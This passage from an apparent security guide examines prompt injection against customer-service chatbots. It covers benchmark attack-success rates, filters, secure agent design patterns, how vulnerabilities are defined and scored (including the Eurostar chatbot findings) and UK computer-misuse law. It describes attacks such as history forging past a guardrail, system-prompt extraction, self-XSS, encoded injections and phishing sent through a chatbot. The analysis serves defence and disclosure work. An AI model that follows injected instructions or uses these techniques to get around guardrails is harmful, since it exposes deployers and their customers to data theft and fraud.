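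A company that wants to help those people needs other evidence, such as a device the owner has used before or an identity document. The request's apparent location is poor evidence, since anyone can change it with a VPN. The company can also delay the change for a few days and alert every email address and phone number on file, so that the real owner can object. A commenter under parable's post said someone had changed their Instagram password and they received no email, text or notification. But a delay also affects honest customers, and a business that sells through Instagram could lose several days of sales while it waits to get its account back.

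## How far defences against prompt injection work

The checks in the safer refund tool would work even if an attacker controlled the model completely. Deployers could do without some of them if developers eliminated prompt injection. Schneier and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both doubt this will happen with today's kind of model, although some newer models resist attacks much better than their predecessors.

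### Why injection may be impossible to eliminate

After the Instagram takeovers, Schneier wrote that attacks of this kind "cannot be blocked as a class". David C, a technical director at the NCSC, had made the technical case for this view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He starts from the contrast with SQL injection, where a database can keep commands and visitors' words apart. An LLM has no such division. Training, filters and labels on untrusted text are meant to add that division from outside, but attackers can reword an attack in endless ways to get past them.

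David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by adding a check, but with an LLM they can only make attacks rarer and less harmful. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without an LLM.

Current models don't keep trusted and untrusted text apart, but developers might build future ones that do. Schneier (July 2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing injection is impossible in the general case. A reader replied that the paper Schneier cited was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might be able to separate the two kinds of text. The reader may be right, but a shop that has to choose a model now can only choose from current ones.

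Attackers can reword their prompts endlessly, which suggests that some attacks will get through but doesn't show how many. A commenter on Schneier's June post argued that a filter can't catch an encoded message that only the model can decode. The Base64 attack on DeepSeek's chatbot worked in much the same way. But a filter can also inspect the model's next attempted action, and an attempt to email customer records to a stranger is suspicious however the attacker disguised the instruction. Attackers can disguise the action too, as Noma did by hiding the data in an image's address.

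After no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, the AI news site The Decoder suggested in July that the model might have solved injection for agents that use a web browser. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Anthropic's description of its browser test in September, the attacks were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result would be little evidence of how Opus 5 handles attacks written for it. Developers have been more cautious. According to the same Decoder article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved.

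The two sides therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Schneier also wrote in July that defenders were getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases. A deployer needs to know how often attacks still succeed and what a successful attacker can do.

### Training the model

Providers train models to follow the instruction hierarchy and to ignore commands hidden in untrusted text. The security company Gray Swan tests how well this works, using a benchmark it created with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The company collected attacks that people had written in public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across models. All are indirect injections, and they cover 37 scenarios, including data theft and unwanted payments.

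Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the chance that an attacker finds a successful attack within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

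Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble a support chatbot that reads a review and can call a refund tool, no attack succeeded within 15 attempts. This is encouraging, but the benchmark doesn't cover attacks where customers type the injection themselves or forge the conversation history.

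The comparison between companies is also less precise than the table's decimal places suggest. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the results and is one of the developers that worked with Gray Swan. The Claude models ran with their general safety filters on but without any designed to stop prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection.

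Scores also depend heavily on the attacks chosen. In the July version of the benchmark, 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. That figure had risen to 4.8% by September, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks. Comparing one model's July score with another's September score would therefore be misleading.

Newer models don't always do better. In the July figures Schneier quotes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% at 15 attempts (lower is better), almost the same as GPT-5.5 at 20.8%. Two less capable variants, Terra and Luna, scored 30.4% and 43.9%, so a deployer that chose one of them to save money could take on more risk. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than Sol.

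A determined group can still defeat any model tested so far. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse one of Gray Swan's competitions, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they broke every model at least once. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was much less common.

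### Why a low success rate can still be too high

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which gives the 63% chance of success mentioned earlier. Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers the chance of success within 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts again has a 63% chance.

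An attacker can spread attempts across many targets. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to 1,000 companies whose agents each have a 1% chance of following its instructions, an average of ten will follow them. In a post about Opus 4.5, Anthropic described a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results from a test of very strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula would predict 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The gap is probably because attacks succeed easily in some situations and rarely in others, so repeating an attack where it rarely works gains little. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

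Resistance to prompt injection also depends on the type of task, so a company that sees only one test result could badly misjudge the risk. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test in February 2026. When it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with up to 200.

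Providers often publish too little to avoid this mistake. In May 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for one type of system, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco, found that models ranked differently when tested over several messages as well as one. Support chats usually last several messages, so a single-message score is a poor guide to them.

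### Adding filters

A filter can check text before the model acts on it, or check the model's answer and tool calls before they take effect. An attack that works on the model 5% of the time and gets past the filter 20% of the time will succeed 1% of the time, provided the two fail independently. They may instead fail together, especially if the filter is another LLM vulnerable to the same wording.

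Anthropic's figures for browser use show how much filters can vary in quality. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic reports that 8.0% of its attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without filters. The company's original safeguards reduced the success rate only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

Filters also have to withstand attackers who adapt. For the September system card, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios with earlier Claude models. The attacker then had 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models, with and without Anthropic's injection filters:

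| Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken, no filter | Scenarios broken, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the filters cut successful attempts by 78% but the number of scenarios broken at least once by only 42%. An attacker with 200 attempts can still break a scenario when most of them are blocked.

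Fable 5.1 did very well on the fixed attacks, but its row in this test mostly reflects the older Opus 4.8, because a separate filter against hacking had passed 95% of the answered requests to that model. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The hacking filter therefore made the system more exposed to prompt injection in this test, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

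Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they plan to attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This is less reassuring for support chatbots, because anyone can open a public chat window, and an attacker can install a popular plugin on their own site and practise there unnoticed. Message limits would help on the live site. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, since an attack will probably take several tries to get right and the failures may reveal it.

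### Designs that limit what an injected model can do

Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that an attack will fail. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the model can be fooled. Their rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger a harmful action. The software around the model enforces this, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

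One example is a furniture shop's chatbot, which answers questions about products and can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. The shop already prevents it from accessing other customers' orders, but two risks remain. An attacker could trick a customer into pasting in text that makes the chatbot leak that customer's data, perhaps through a link or image. A customer could also get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and post a screenshot.

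The simplest design puts a **topic classifier** in front of the chatbot to reject messages that aren't about furniture. It turns away a few genuine customers but has few other drawbacks for the business. It is also easy to evade, because it accepts or rejects each message as a whole, and a message can combine a furniture question with something else.

The **action-selector** design is much stricter. The developers list requests that customers might make and that are safe to carry out. Software measures how closely each message matches the requests on the list, much as RAG matches questions to passages. If a listed request is close enough, the system carries it out and sends the customer the result. An attacker might still manipulate the match, but could only trigger something the shop had already decided to allow.

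The drawback is that the chatbot can't help with anything the developers didn't anticipate. If they require a close match, it will reject more genuine customers, and if they accept a loose one, it will do the wrong thing more often. Olivia, the McDonald's hiring chatbot, seems to have resisted injection in a similar way.

The third design, **context minimisation**, lets the model write the answer but removes the customer's message first. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to persuade it to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its answer from the cleaned-up request and the search results. The persuasive text is no longer there to influence the price, but the model also loses any other detail the customer mentioned, such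 as needing room for a wheelchair, unless the search included it.

For the furniture shop, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the chatbot doesn't search product reviews. Some real shops' chatbots do, as the plugin study found, and many agents also have to read forms or emails. Three of the paper's other designs suit these cases, and the table applies them to attacks from earlier sections:

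| Design | Attack it would limit | What the agent loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan-then-execute:** the model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | A toaster review that orders a refund | It can't choose a new action because of what it reads | The review can still distort the answer |
| **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each review and returns only a restricted value, such as a score | A bottle review that promotes a rival | It can't quote or explain the reviews | A review can earn a false score |
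| **Dual LLM:** a model without tools reads the text, and the model with tools never sees it | A contact form that asks for other customers' email addresses | It can't look up new information to answer questions in the form | The reply may contain the attacker's text or links |

Plan-then-execute doesn't help if the attacker makes the request, as in Zenity's emails to the copy of McKinsey's agent. David C recommends a rule that covers this case, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model that processes text from someone should drop to that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would have no more access to the customer database than the stranger does, but it could still acknowledge the message or pass it to an employee.

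Software companies have begun building similar restrictions into their products. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines filters and markings on untrusted text with a system called FIDES, which aims to prevent indirect injection through fixed rules about where information may flow. Such rules can block a forbidden transfer every time, but only if the developers have correctly identified the untrusted sources and dangerous transfers.

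Another option is to have a person approve each sensitive action, which leaves the agent more freedom. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and an employee who sees hundreds of harmless requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

A shop can use different designs for different tasks. A model with no tools and no customer data could answer questions about sofas freely, since the worst likely result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. Returns and cancellations could go through an action selector, along with the ownership checks that any account change needs. Customers would lose some flexibility only where a mistake could cost them money or expose their data.

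## What counts as a vulnerability in a chatbot

A chatbot with no tools and no customer data can still do things its deployer dislikes. For example, a tester might get a furniture shop's chatbot to recite its system prompt and report this as a vulnerability, and the shop might answer that nobody could do harm with the text. Testers and companies often disagree in this way. Four findings about Eurostar's chatbot led to an unusually detailed public argument about which of them were vulnerabilities.

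### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and unwanted answers

The most widely used definition comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. That means an attacker can read something private, change something without permission or stop the system from working. The definition also covers behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

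A weakness is a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is a case of it in a particular product. GCVE's database page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes the weakness behind prompt injection and lists 19 vulnerabilities that result from it. One is in an Amazon toolkit for building agents, where injected text could bypass the step that asks a user to approve a command. If David C of the NCSC is right that LLMs can't separate instructions from data, nearly every chatbot has this weakness, so calling a chatbot vulnerable for that reason alone wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix.

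Unwanted model behaviour is an answer the deployer dislikes, such as a rude or false one, and it can occur without an attacker. A hardening suggestion is a change that would make attacks harder, although the tester hasn't found an attack it would stop. An example is setting a Content Security Policy on a page where the tester found no way to insert code. If someone later finds a way, the missing policy contributes to a real attack, as it did in Quarkslab's test.

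Some organisations still use an older CVE definition. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* and *Vulnerabilities*, from the US standards institute NIST, both describe a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" that is typically fixed by changing the code. A model's learned tendency to follow injected text fits the newer wording about behaviour better, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

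The newer rules still exclude some model behaviour. The CVE Program tells the organisations that assign its numbers not to count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. These organisations also shouldn't count a way around a detection method that is widely known to be imperfect, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. But they may not refuse a number just because the product uses AI.

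In practice, the flaw is usually in the software around the model. Members of the CVE program's AI working group made this point to the CVE Board while drafting advice on when prompt injection should get a CVE number. NVIDIA argues that when attackers copy a model by asking it many questions, the model is working normally and the fault is in the application's access control and its handling of the output. Meta similarly attributed the Instagram takeovers to recovery software that failed to check an email address.

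### What depends on the label

*Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti earned more than $50,000 by testing customer service chatbots over a few weekends. One of his attacks used a common feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. He forged a sender's address so that the chatbot took him for a genuine customer, then got it to send someone else a phishing message from the company's own mailbox. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* also covers ways to get past two-factor authentication and obtain other people's one-time codes. All of these attacks affect someone other than the attacker.

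The security engineer John Russell sent Microsoft four reports about its Copilot assistant, including a leaked system prompt and a way to run commands in Copilot's sandbox, an environment meant to isolate code from everything else. Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion. TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* describes the argument that followed over whether these were security flaws or known limits of LLMs.

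Microsoft treated another Copilot prompt injection very differently in August 2026. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the security company Varonis had found that a specially written link could make Copilot run a prompt without the user's consent and send out data from connected applications. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and gave it a CVE number, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Unlike the researcher in the previous case, Varonis had shown how to take a victim's data.

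Whether a flaw is labelled a vulnerability also affects whether it gets fixed and published. When a company closes a report as invalid, its engineers may never see it. Other users of the same software can learn from a CVE number that they need to act, but many chatbot flaws will never get one. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns numbers only for software it distributes, not for problems on its own servers, and never for misconfigurations or extra layers of defence. A company that fixes a serious leak on its own server may see no reason to request a CVE number, so a missing number is poor evidence that a flaw was harmless.

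Whether a finding belongs in a report also depends on who asked for the report. The penetration testers at cirosec regularly find missing or badly configured Content Security Policies and treat them as weaknesses worth fixing. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings*, which lists what the bug bounty platform normally rejects, includes opinions about these policies. The list applies mainly to bounty and disclosure programmes, while the exclusions for a commissioned test depend on that test's own rules. This difference is reasonable because a company that pays for a thorough review wants advice on hardening, while one that receives many uninvited reports mostly wants those that require action.

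### Eurostar's four findings

Ross Donald, head of core penetration testing at the British security company Pen Test Partners, found Eurostar's chatbot while planning a train trip, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar hadn't commissioned the test, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) points out, but it did have a vulnerability disclosure programme. Pen Test Partners published the findings on 22 December 2025, after a long struggle, described in a later section, to get a reply.

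| Finding | What Donald showed | What he did not show |
|---|---|---|
| The server checked only the latest message's signature | He could alter earlier messages and get them to the model | Access to anything beyond the model |
| The model revealed its system prompt and its name | He could read both | Access to another customer's data |
| The chat window displayed answers as unfiltered HTML | He could insert HTML and JavaScript into his own chat | Code running in anyone else's browser |
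| The server didn't validate conversation and message IDs | It accepted simple words and numbers as IDs | Access to another customer's conversation |

The first finding made the next two easier. Eurostar's guardrail signed the messages it approved, but the server verified only the latest signature, so Donald could rewrite an earlier message to contain the injection and send a harmless one last. This is history forging, and here it also let the altered text avoid the guardrail.

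Donald then asked the model about itself, and its reply revealed its instructions. These included writing its answers in HTML, so he got it to write different HTML, which the chat window displayed without sanitizing it. He used only harmless examples, according to Willing, and Hackaday notes that the result could reach only him.

The fourth finding is the least certain. Donald saw a "clear path" from the unchecked IDs to stored XSS, but he didn't test the full attack, which would require a victim's browser to load the attacker's conversation. Pen Test Partners told City AM that it had not tried to reach other users' conversations, and doing so would have been out of scope. The lack of a full test therefore doesn't show that the attack would have failed.

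But the server accepting "hello" as an ID doesn't show that the attack would have worked either. The server might have started a new, empty conversation under that name. Even if it did reopen old conversations, an attacker would have to learn a victim's long random ID, or get the victim's browser to use an ID the attacker had chosen.

Some news reports made the findings sound worse. Hackread called the flaws critical. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* suggested that an altered message might extract sensitive customer data, then explained that Eurostar hadn't connected its customer database to the chatbot. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data, and nothing Donald published contradicts this.

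### D'Angelo's objection

Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing LLM applications, replied that most of this wasn't a vulnerability. His argument runs as follows:

1. A vulnerability generally means that someone has crossed a security boundary, such as a login check or the separation between two users.
2. It also requires demonstrated impact, such as stolen data or an unauthorised action.
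3. Donald's post demonstrates neither.
4. The findings are therefore a mixture of expected LLM behaviour, opportunities for hardening and one low-severity web bug.

The web bug is the unfiltered HTML, which D'Angelo thinks Eurostar should fix, though he points out that it was only self-XSS. Getting past the guardrail lets a user steer a public help chatbot with different words, which he regards as normal for an LLM unless the guardrail also controls access to something. He doesn't consider system prompts secret either, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. His job gives him a professional interest in the subject, but not clearly in a narrow definition, since a company that sells testing might do better if more test results counted as vulnerabilities.

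The third premise is largely right about impact. Donald wrote that the injection didn't expose other users' data, and D'Angelo quotes him as saying the issues "weren't desperately serious". It is less clear whether Donald crossed a boundary. Eurostar had built a signature system to let only approved messages reach the model, and he got unapproved ones through. That looks like a violation of an implicit security policy, and the CVE definition includes such violations.

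The CVE rule about imperfect detection doesn't clearly excuse Eurostar either. Donald found that the server skipped the check on older messages, which is a specific flaw in the implementation. If he had only found a wording that fooled the guardrail, he would have shown just that filters make mistakes. It is less clear whether the flaw had enough impact to count as a vulnerability, because an attacker who got past this guardrail gained little except a less restricted conversation. The CVE Program tells its numbering organisations to assign a number if they still can't decide after a reasonable effort, so its rules slightly favour Donald in a borderline case.

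Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. The CVE definition requires that someone *can* exploit a flaw, and the rules call for reasonable evidence of this, not a completed attack. HackerOne is stricter and rejects theoretical problems without demonstrated real-world impact. Other CVE Program guidance also partly supports D'Angelo, since it advises against assigning a CVE number when the only vulnerable set-ups lack real-world relevance.

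Uninvited testers have difficulty meeting a strict requirement to demonstrate impact, because they usually aren't allowed to touch other customers' data. Instead, they can often open the chatbot in two browsers, plant harmless text in one conversation and try to load that conversation in the other browser, which affects only themselves. If Eurostar's rules allowed it, this test could have settled whether the server reopened conversations by ID. Only Eurostar could safely check whether code would run on an employee's screen.

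One of the two reasons Donald's post gave for taking the findings seriously was that Eurostar might later let the chatbot handle bookings or personal data. Companies do add such features, and it's much cheaper to repair the design beforehand. That is a reason to harden the chatbot, but it doesn't make the flaws vulnerabilities. If possible future features were enough, almost any flaw in any chatbot would count as one.

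His other reason, that a saved conversation might later run code in someone else's browser, is better because it concerns the system as it existed then. Lenovo's chatbot had a similar flaw, which became dangerous as soon as a support agent opened the chat. Nobody has published whether Eurostar's employees could open its chatbot's conversations. The HTML flaw was therefore a vulnerability, probably of low severity, while the unchecked IDs were a possible vulnerability that Eurostar needed to investigate. D'Angelo is right about the system prompt unless it contained secrets, and nobody has reported that it did.

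### How severity scores work

Companies often rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 adds a figure for impact to one for how easy the attack is. When the harm stays within the vulnerable component, the impact is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low loss and 0.56 for high loss. The figure for ease is about 3.9 if anyone can attack over the internet without an account or a victim's help, and about 2.8 if the victim has to do something first. The score is the total rounded up to one decimal place, or zero if the impact is zero.

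Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let instructions hidden in an email or file manipulate its summaries. The rating is based on a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and the need for some action by the victim. These give an impact of about 4.2 and a score of 7.1, which counts as high.

A tester and a deployer can agree on every fact about an attack and still score it differently. If a leaked system prompt contains only stock instructions, a tester who rates the leak as a low loss of confidentiality gets 5.3, a medium severity, while a deployer who doesn't consider the prompt confidential gets zero. The formula can't settle the dispute because the loss of confidentiality is one of the inputs they each have to judge.

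Bounty programmes often rank flaws on their own scales. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's has eight categories, with attacks that change a victim's account or data at the top. Programmes may also require an attack to work reliably. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that an agent hijacking must succeed at least half the time to qualify under OpenAI's safety programme. This requirement saves staff from investigating flukes, but it can exclude real risks, since an attacker can repeat an attack that works only 10% of the time.

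### Four hard cases

**A leaked system prompt.** According to StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM07*, OWASP says deployers shouldn't treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. Google (2023) accepted reports of a leaked prompt only when the prompt contained sensitive information, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set the same condition. Leaking a prompt that just tells a shop's chatbot to be friendly and discuss only bottles is unwanted behaviour, but the shop has a vulnerability if the prompt contains a database password. The right repair is then to change the password and store it elsewhere, rather than train the model not to reveal it.

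Some prompts fall between these. A prompt might contain the largest discount the chatbot may offer, which isn't a password but would help a customer who wants to bargain. SecureFlag's *System Prompt Leakage Vulnerability in LLM* also warns that a leaked prompt can help attackers work out the guardrails. This is true, but attackers can often learn the same thing by trying different messages, so an ordinary prompt rarely helps them much.

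**An offensive answer.** A customer who coaxes a chatbot into insulting its own company can post an embarrassing screenshot, but hasn't gained access to anything. Google's 2023 rules excluded such answers in the user's own session and referred them to a separate channel. OpenAI's safety programme also excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. If an attacker could plant a product review that made the chatbot insult other customers, the same words would be a loss of integrity, because the attacker would control what other people see on the company's website.

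A chatbot may promise an 80% discount that the company doesn't offer, either by mistake or because a customer talked it into it. The company may have a legal or commercial problem in either case, but if the checkout still charges full price, the customer has changed only the text of a chat. In Tenable's test, by contrast, the AI travel agent set a trip's price to zero and then booked the trip. A tester who reports a discount should therefore check whether any system besides the chatbot accepts it, preferably without completing a purchase.

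Free coding help is probably the most practical use of a guardrail flaw like Eurostar's, and the deployer pays for it. One person's use costs very little, but if an answer costs one cent, a script that requests 1,000 an hour costs the company $240 a day. Such a script could also soon use up a shop's fixed monthly quota, leaving it without a working chatbot.

The CVE Program generally doesn't count brute-force exhaustion of a system's resources as a vulnerability, but it allows a CVE number for a product that lacks the common defences against it. A support chatbot that occasionally answers a coding question is therefore showing unwanted behaviour, but one with no limit on requests may have a vulnerability. Bounty programmes often accept fewer of these reports. HackerOne excludes most issues with request limits. *Responsible Disclosure Exceptions*, from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, does too,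 and also excludes self-XSS that can't harm other users.

### OWASP's categories and what bounties exclude

Testers often label a finding with an OWASP category, which can make a minor problem look like an established vulnerability. OWASP's 2025 list covers ten kinds of risk for people who build LLM applications, and the *LLM Top 10 Pentest Playbook* turns each one into a set of tests. Not every example of these risks qualifies for a bounty. The exclusions in the table below come from the Google, OpenAI and HackerOne rules, and the last column applies their general requirement of a security impact to support chatbots.

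| OWASP category | What programmes tend to exclude | What would probably qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Steering one's own chat | Changing a victim's account |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Software versions and error messages | Another customer's records |
| Supply chain | No specific exclusion | A flawed plugin that attackers can exploit |
| Data and model poisoning | No specific exclusion | Planted text that harms other customers |
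| Improper output handling | Self-XSS | Code running in an employee's browser |
| Excessive agency | Purely theoretical misuse | An unauthorised refund or booking |
| System prompt leakage | A prompt without sensitive information | A working password in the prompt |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | No specific exclusion | A search that returns another customer's documents |
| Misinformation | False answers in one's own chat | An attacker's false answers in other people's chats |
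| Unbounded consumption | Most missing request limits | A few requests that stop the service |

News reports can oversimplify these rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that prompt injection was out of scope, while TechRadar listed it among the flaws the programme covered. The likely explanation is that Google pays for an injection that changes a victim's account, but not for one that only changes what the model says. A tester who read only the SecurityWeek article might not report an attack worth thousands of dollars.

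OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks that don't meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability, including attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent. Staff can move reports between this programme and the security one, so testers don't have to classify them correctly.

Few shops could run two programmes, but they can change the standard exclusions. HackerOne tells customers who want reports it would normally reject to say so on their page. A deployer that pays for every chatbot answer could ask for reports of ways around its message limits. One whose employees read chatbot transcripts could ask for self-XSS reports and check for itself whether the code runs on the employees' screens.

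## Who has permission to test a chatbot

A customer can ask a support chatbot almost anything, but a tester who rewrites requests or opens other people's records may be committing a crime, even if they report every flaw and ask for nothing in return. That depends largely on whether someone with the authority to approve the test has done so. Companies give this permission in several ways, and some testers proceed without it.

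### Four kinds of testing

| Kind of testing | Who gives permission | Usual limits | Who owns the findings | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned penetration test | The company, by contract | Named systems, dates and methods | The company | The tester, only if the company agrees |
| Vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) | The company, to anyone who follows its published rules | Listed systems, no disruption, no access to other people's data | Usually the tester | The tester, often after a fix or an agreed date |
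| Bug bounty | The company, to anyone who accepts its terms, or only to people it invites | As for a VDP | Depends on the terms | Often only with the company's consent |
| Uninvited research | Nobody | The law and the researcher's own judgement | The researcher | The researcher, at their own legal risk |

A contract or a vulnerability disclosure programme usually sets what a tester may do, and the terms vary. Quarkslab's testers had a contract that allowed them to take over an administrator's account on a live system. Ross Donald had no contract with Eurostar, but the company had a disclosure programme, and other users' conversations were out of scope. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry had neither a contract nor a disclosure programme to cover them when they tried a password on McDonald's hiring website.

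Permission to test doesn't depend on payment, so a VDP that pays nothing can authorise as much testing as a generous bounty. Testers can misread a bounty's exclusions because companies often use "out of scope" for two different things. One is a type of finding the programme won't pay for, such as self-XSS, which a tester may still be free to look for. The other is a whole system left off the programme's list, which the company hasn't agreed to let anyone test.

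### Why the shop's permission may not be enough

Suppose a shop hires someone to attack its chatbot, which a vendor runs. The tester's requests go to the vendor's server, which also holds other shops' settings and transcripts. The shop can permit tests of its own system prompt, but it can't give permission on behalf of the other shops. If the tester changes a conversation identifier and the server returns another shop's chat, the tester has opened a record that the first shop had no right to give them access to.

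The model provider may object too, since its usage policies forbid certain requests and it can close accounts that send them. With a typical WordPress plugin, the account belongs to the shop, so a tester who sends hundreds of jailbreak attempts could cause their own client to lose access to the model. If the plugin vendor holds the account, other shops might lose their chatbots as well.

A good testing contract lists every company whose machines the test will reach and includes written consent from each. If the chatbot's vendor refuses, the tester can sometimes work on a separate copy of the chatbot, although the copy may lack the mistakes in the live version's settings.

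The same problem arises when a report about one company's product reveals a flaw in another's. GitHub, which hosts program code, says in its bounty terms that it will pass details of a report to an affected company only after that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher. The promise protects the researcher afterwards, but GitHub can't authorise the original test on the other company's behalf.

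### The law in Britain

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to use a computer intending to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right. A tester who tries to get access and fails can still commit the offence.

A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) works under the UK's Computer Misuse Act because it gives testers consent in advance. Wanting to help the company does not replace that consent, because the Act has no public interest defence. A proposal submitted in evidence to the UK Parliament would change the definition of unauthorised access to take account of what the tester reasonably believed. Carroll and Curry could have used such a rule to argue that they reasonably believed McDonald's would want to know about the password.

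An investigation can be alarming even if nothing comes of it. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly connected his research to WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread worldwide in 2017.

Politicians have tried several times to add a defence. The CyberUp Campaign, which supports reform, reports in *Latest News* that members withdrew amendments to three bills between January 2025 and February 2026. One of the last proposals, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), would only have made the government review whether researchers needed a defence.

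The government promised its own version in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced that a National Security Bill would update the Act. People briefed on the plans told the news site The Record that the defence would be very narrow. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, it would:

- apply only to scanning systems that are connected to the internet
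- require researchers to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability
- require them to do the work themselves, without directing anyone else
- protect only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold.

That is about 0.4% of the sector's nearly 70,000 workers. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal and had to balance research against national security. Officials reportedly fear that criminals could exploit a broad defence.

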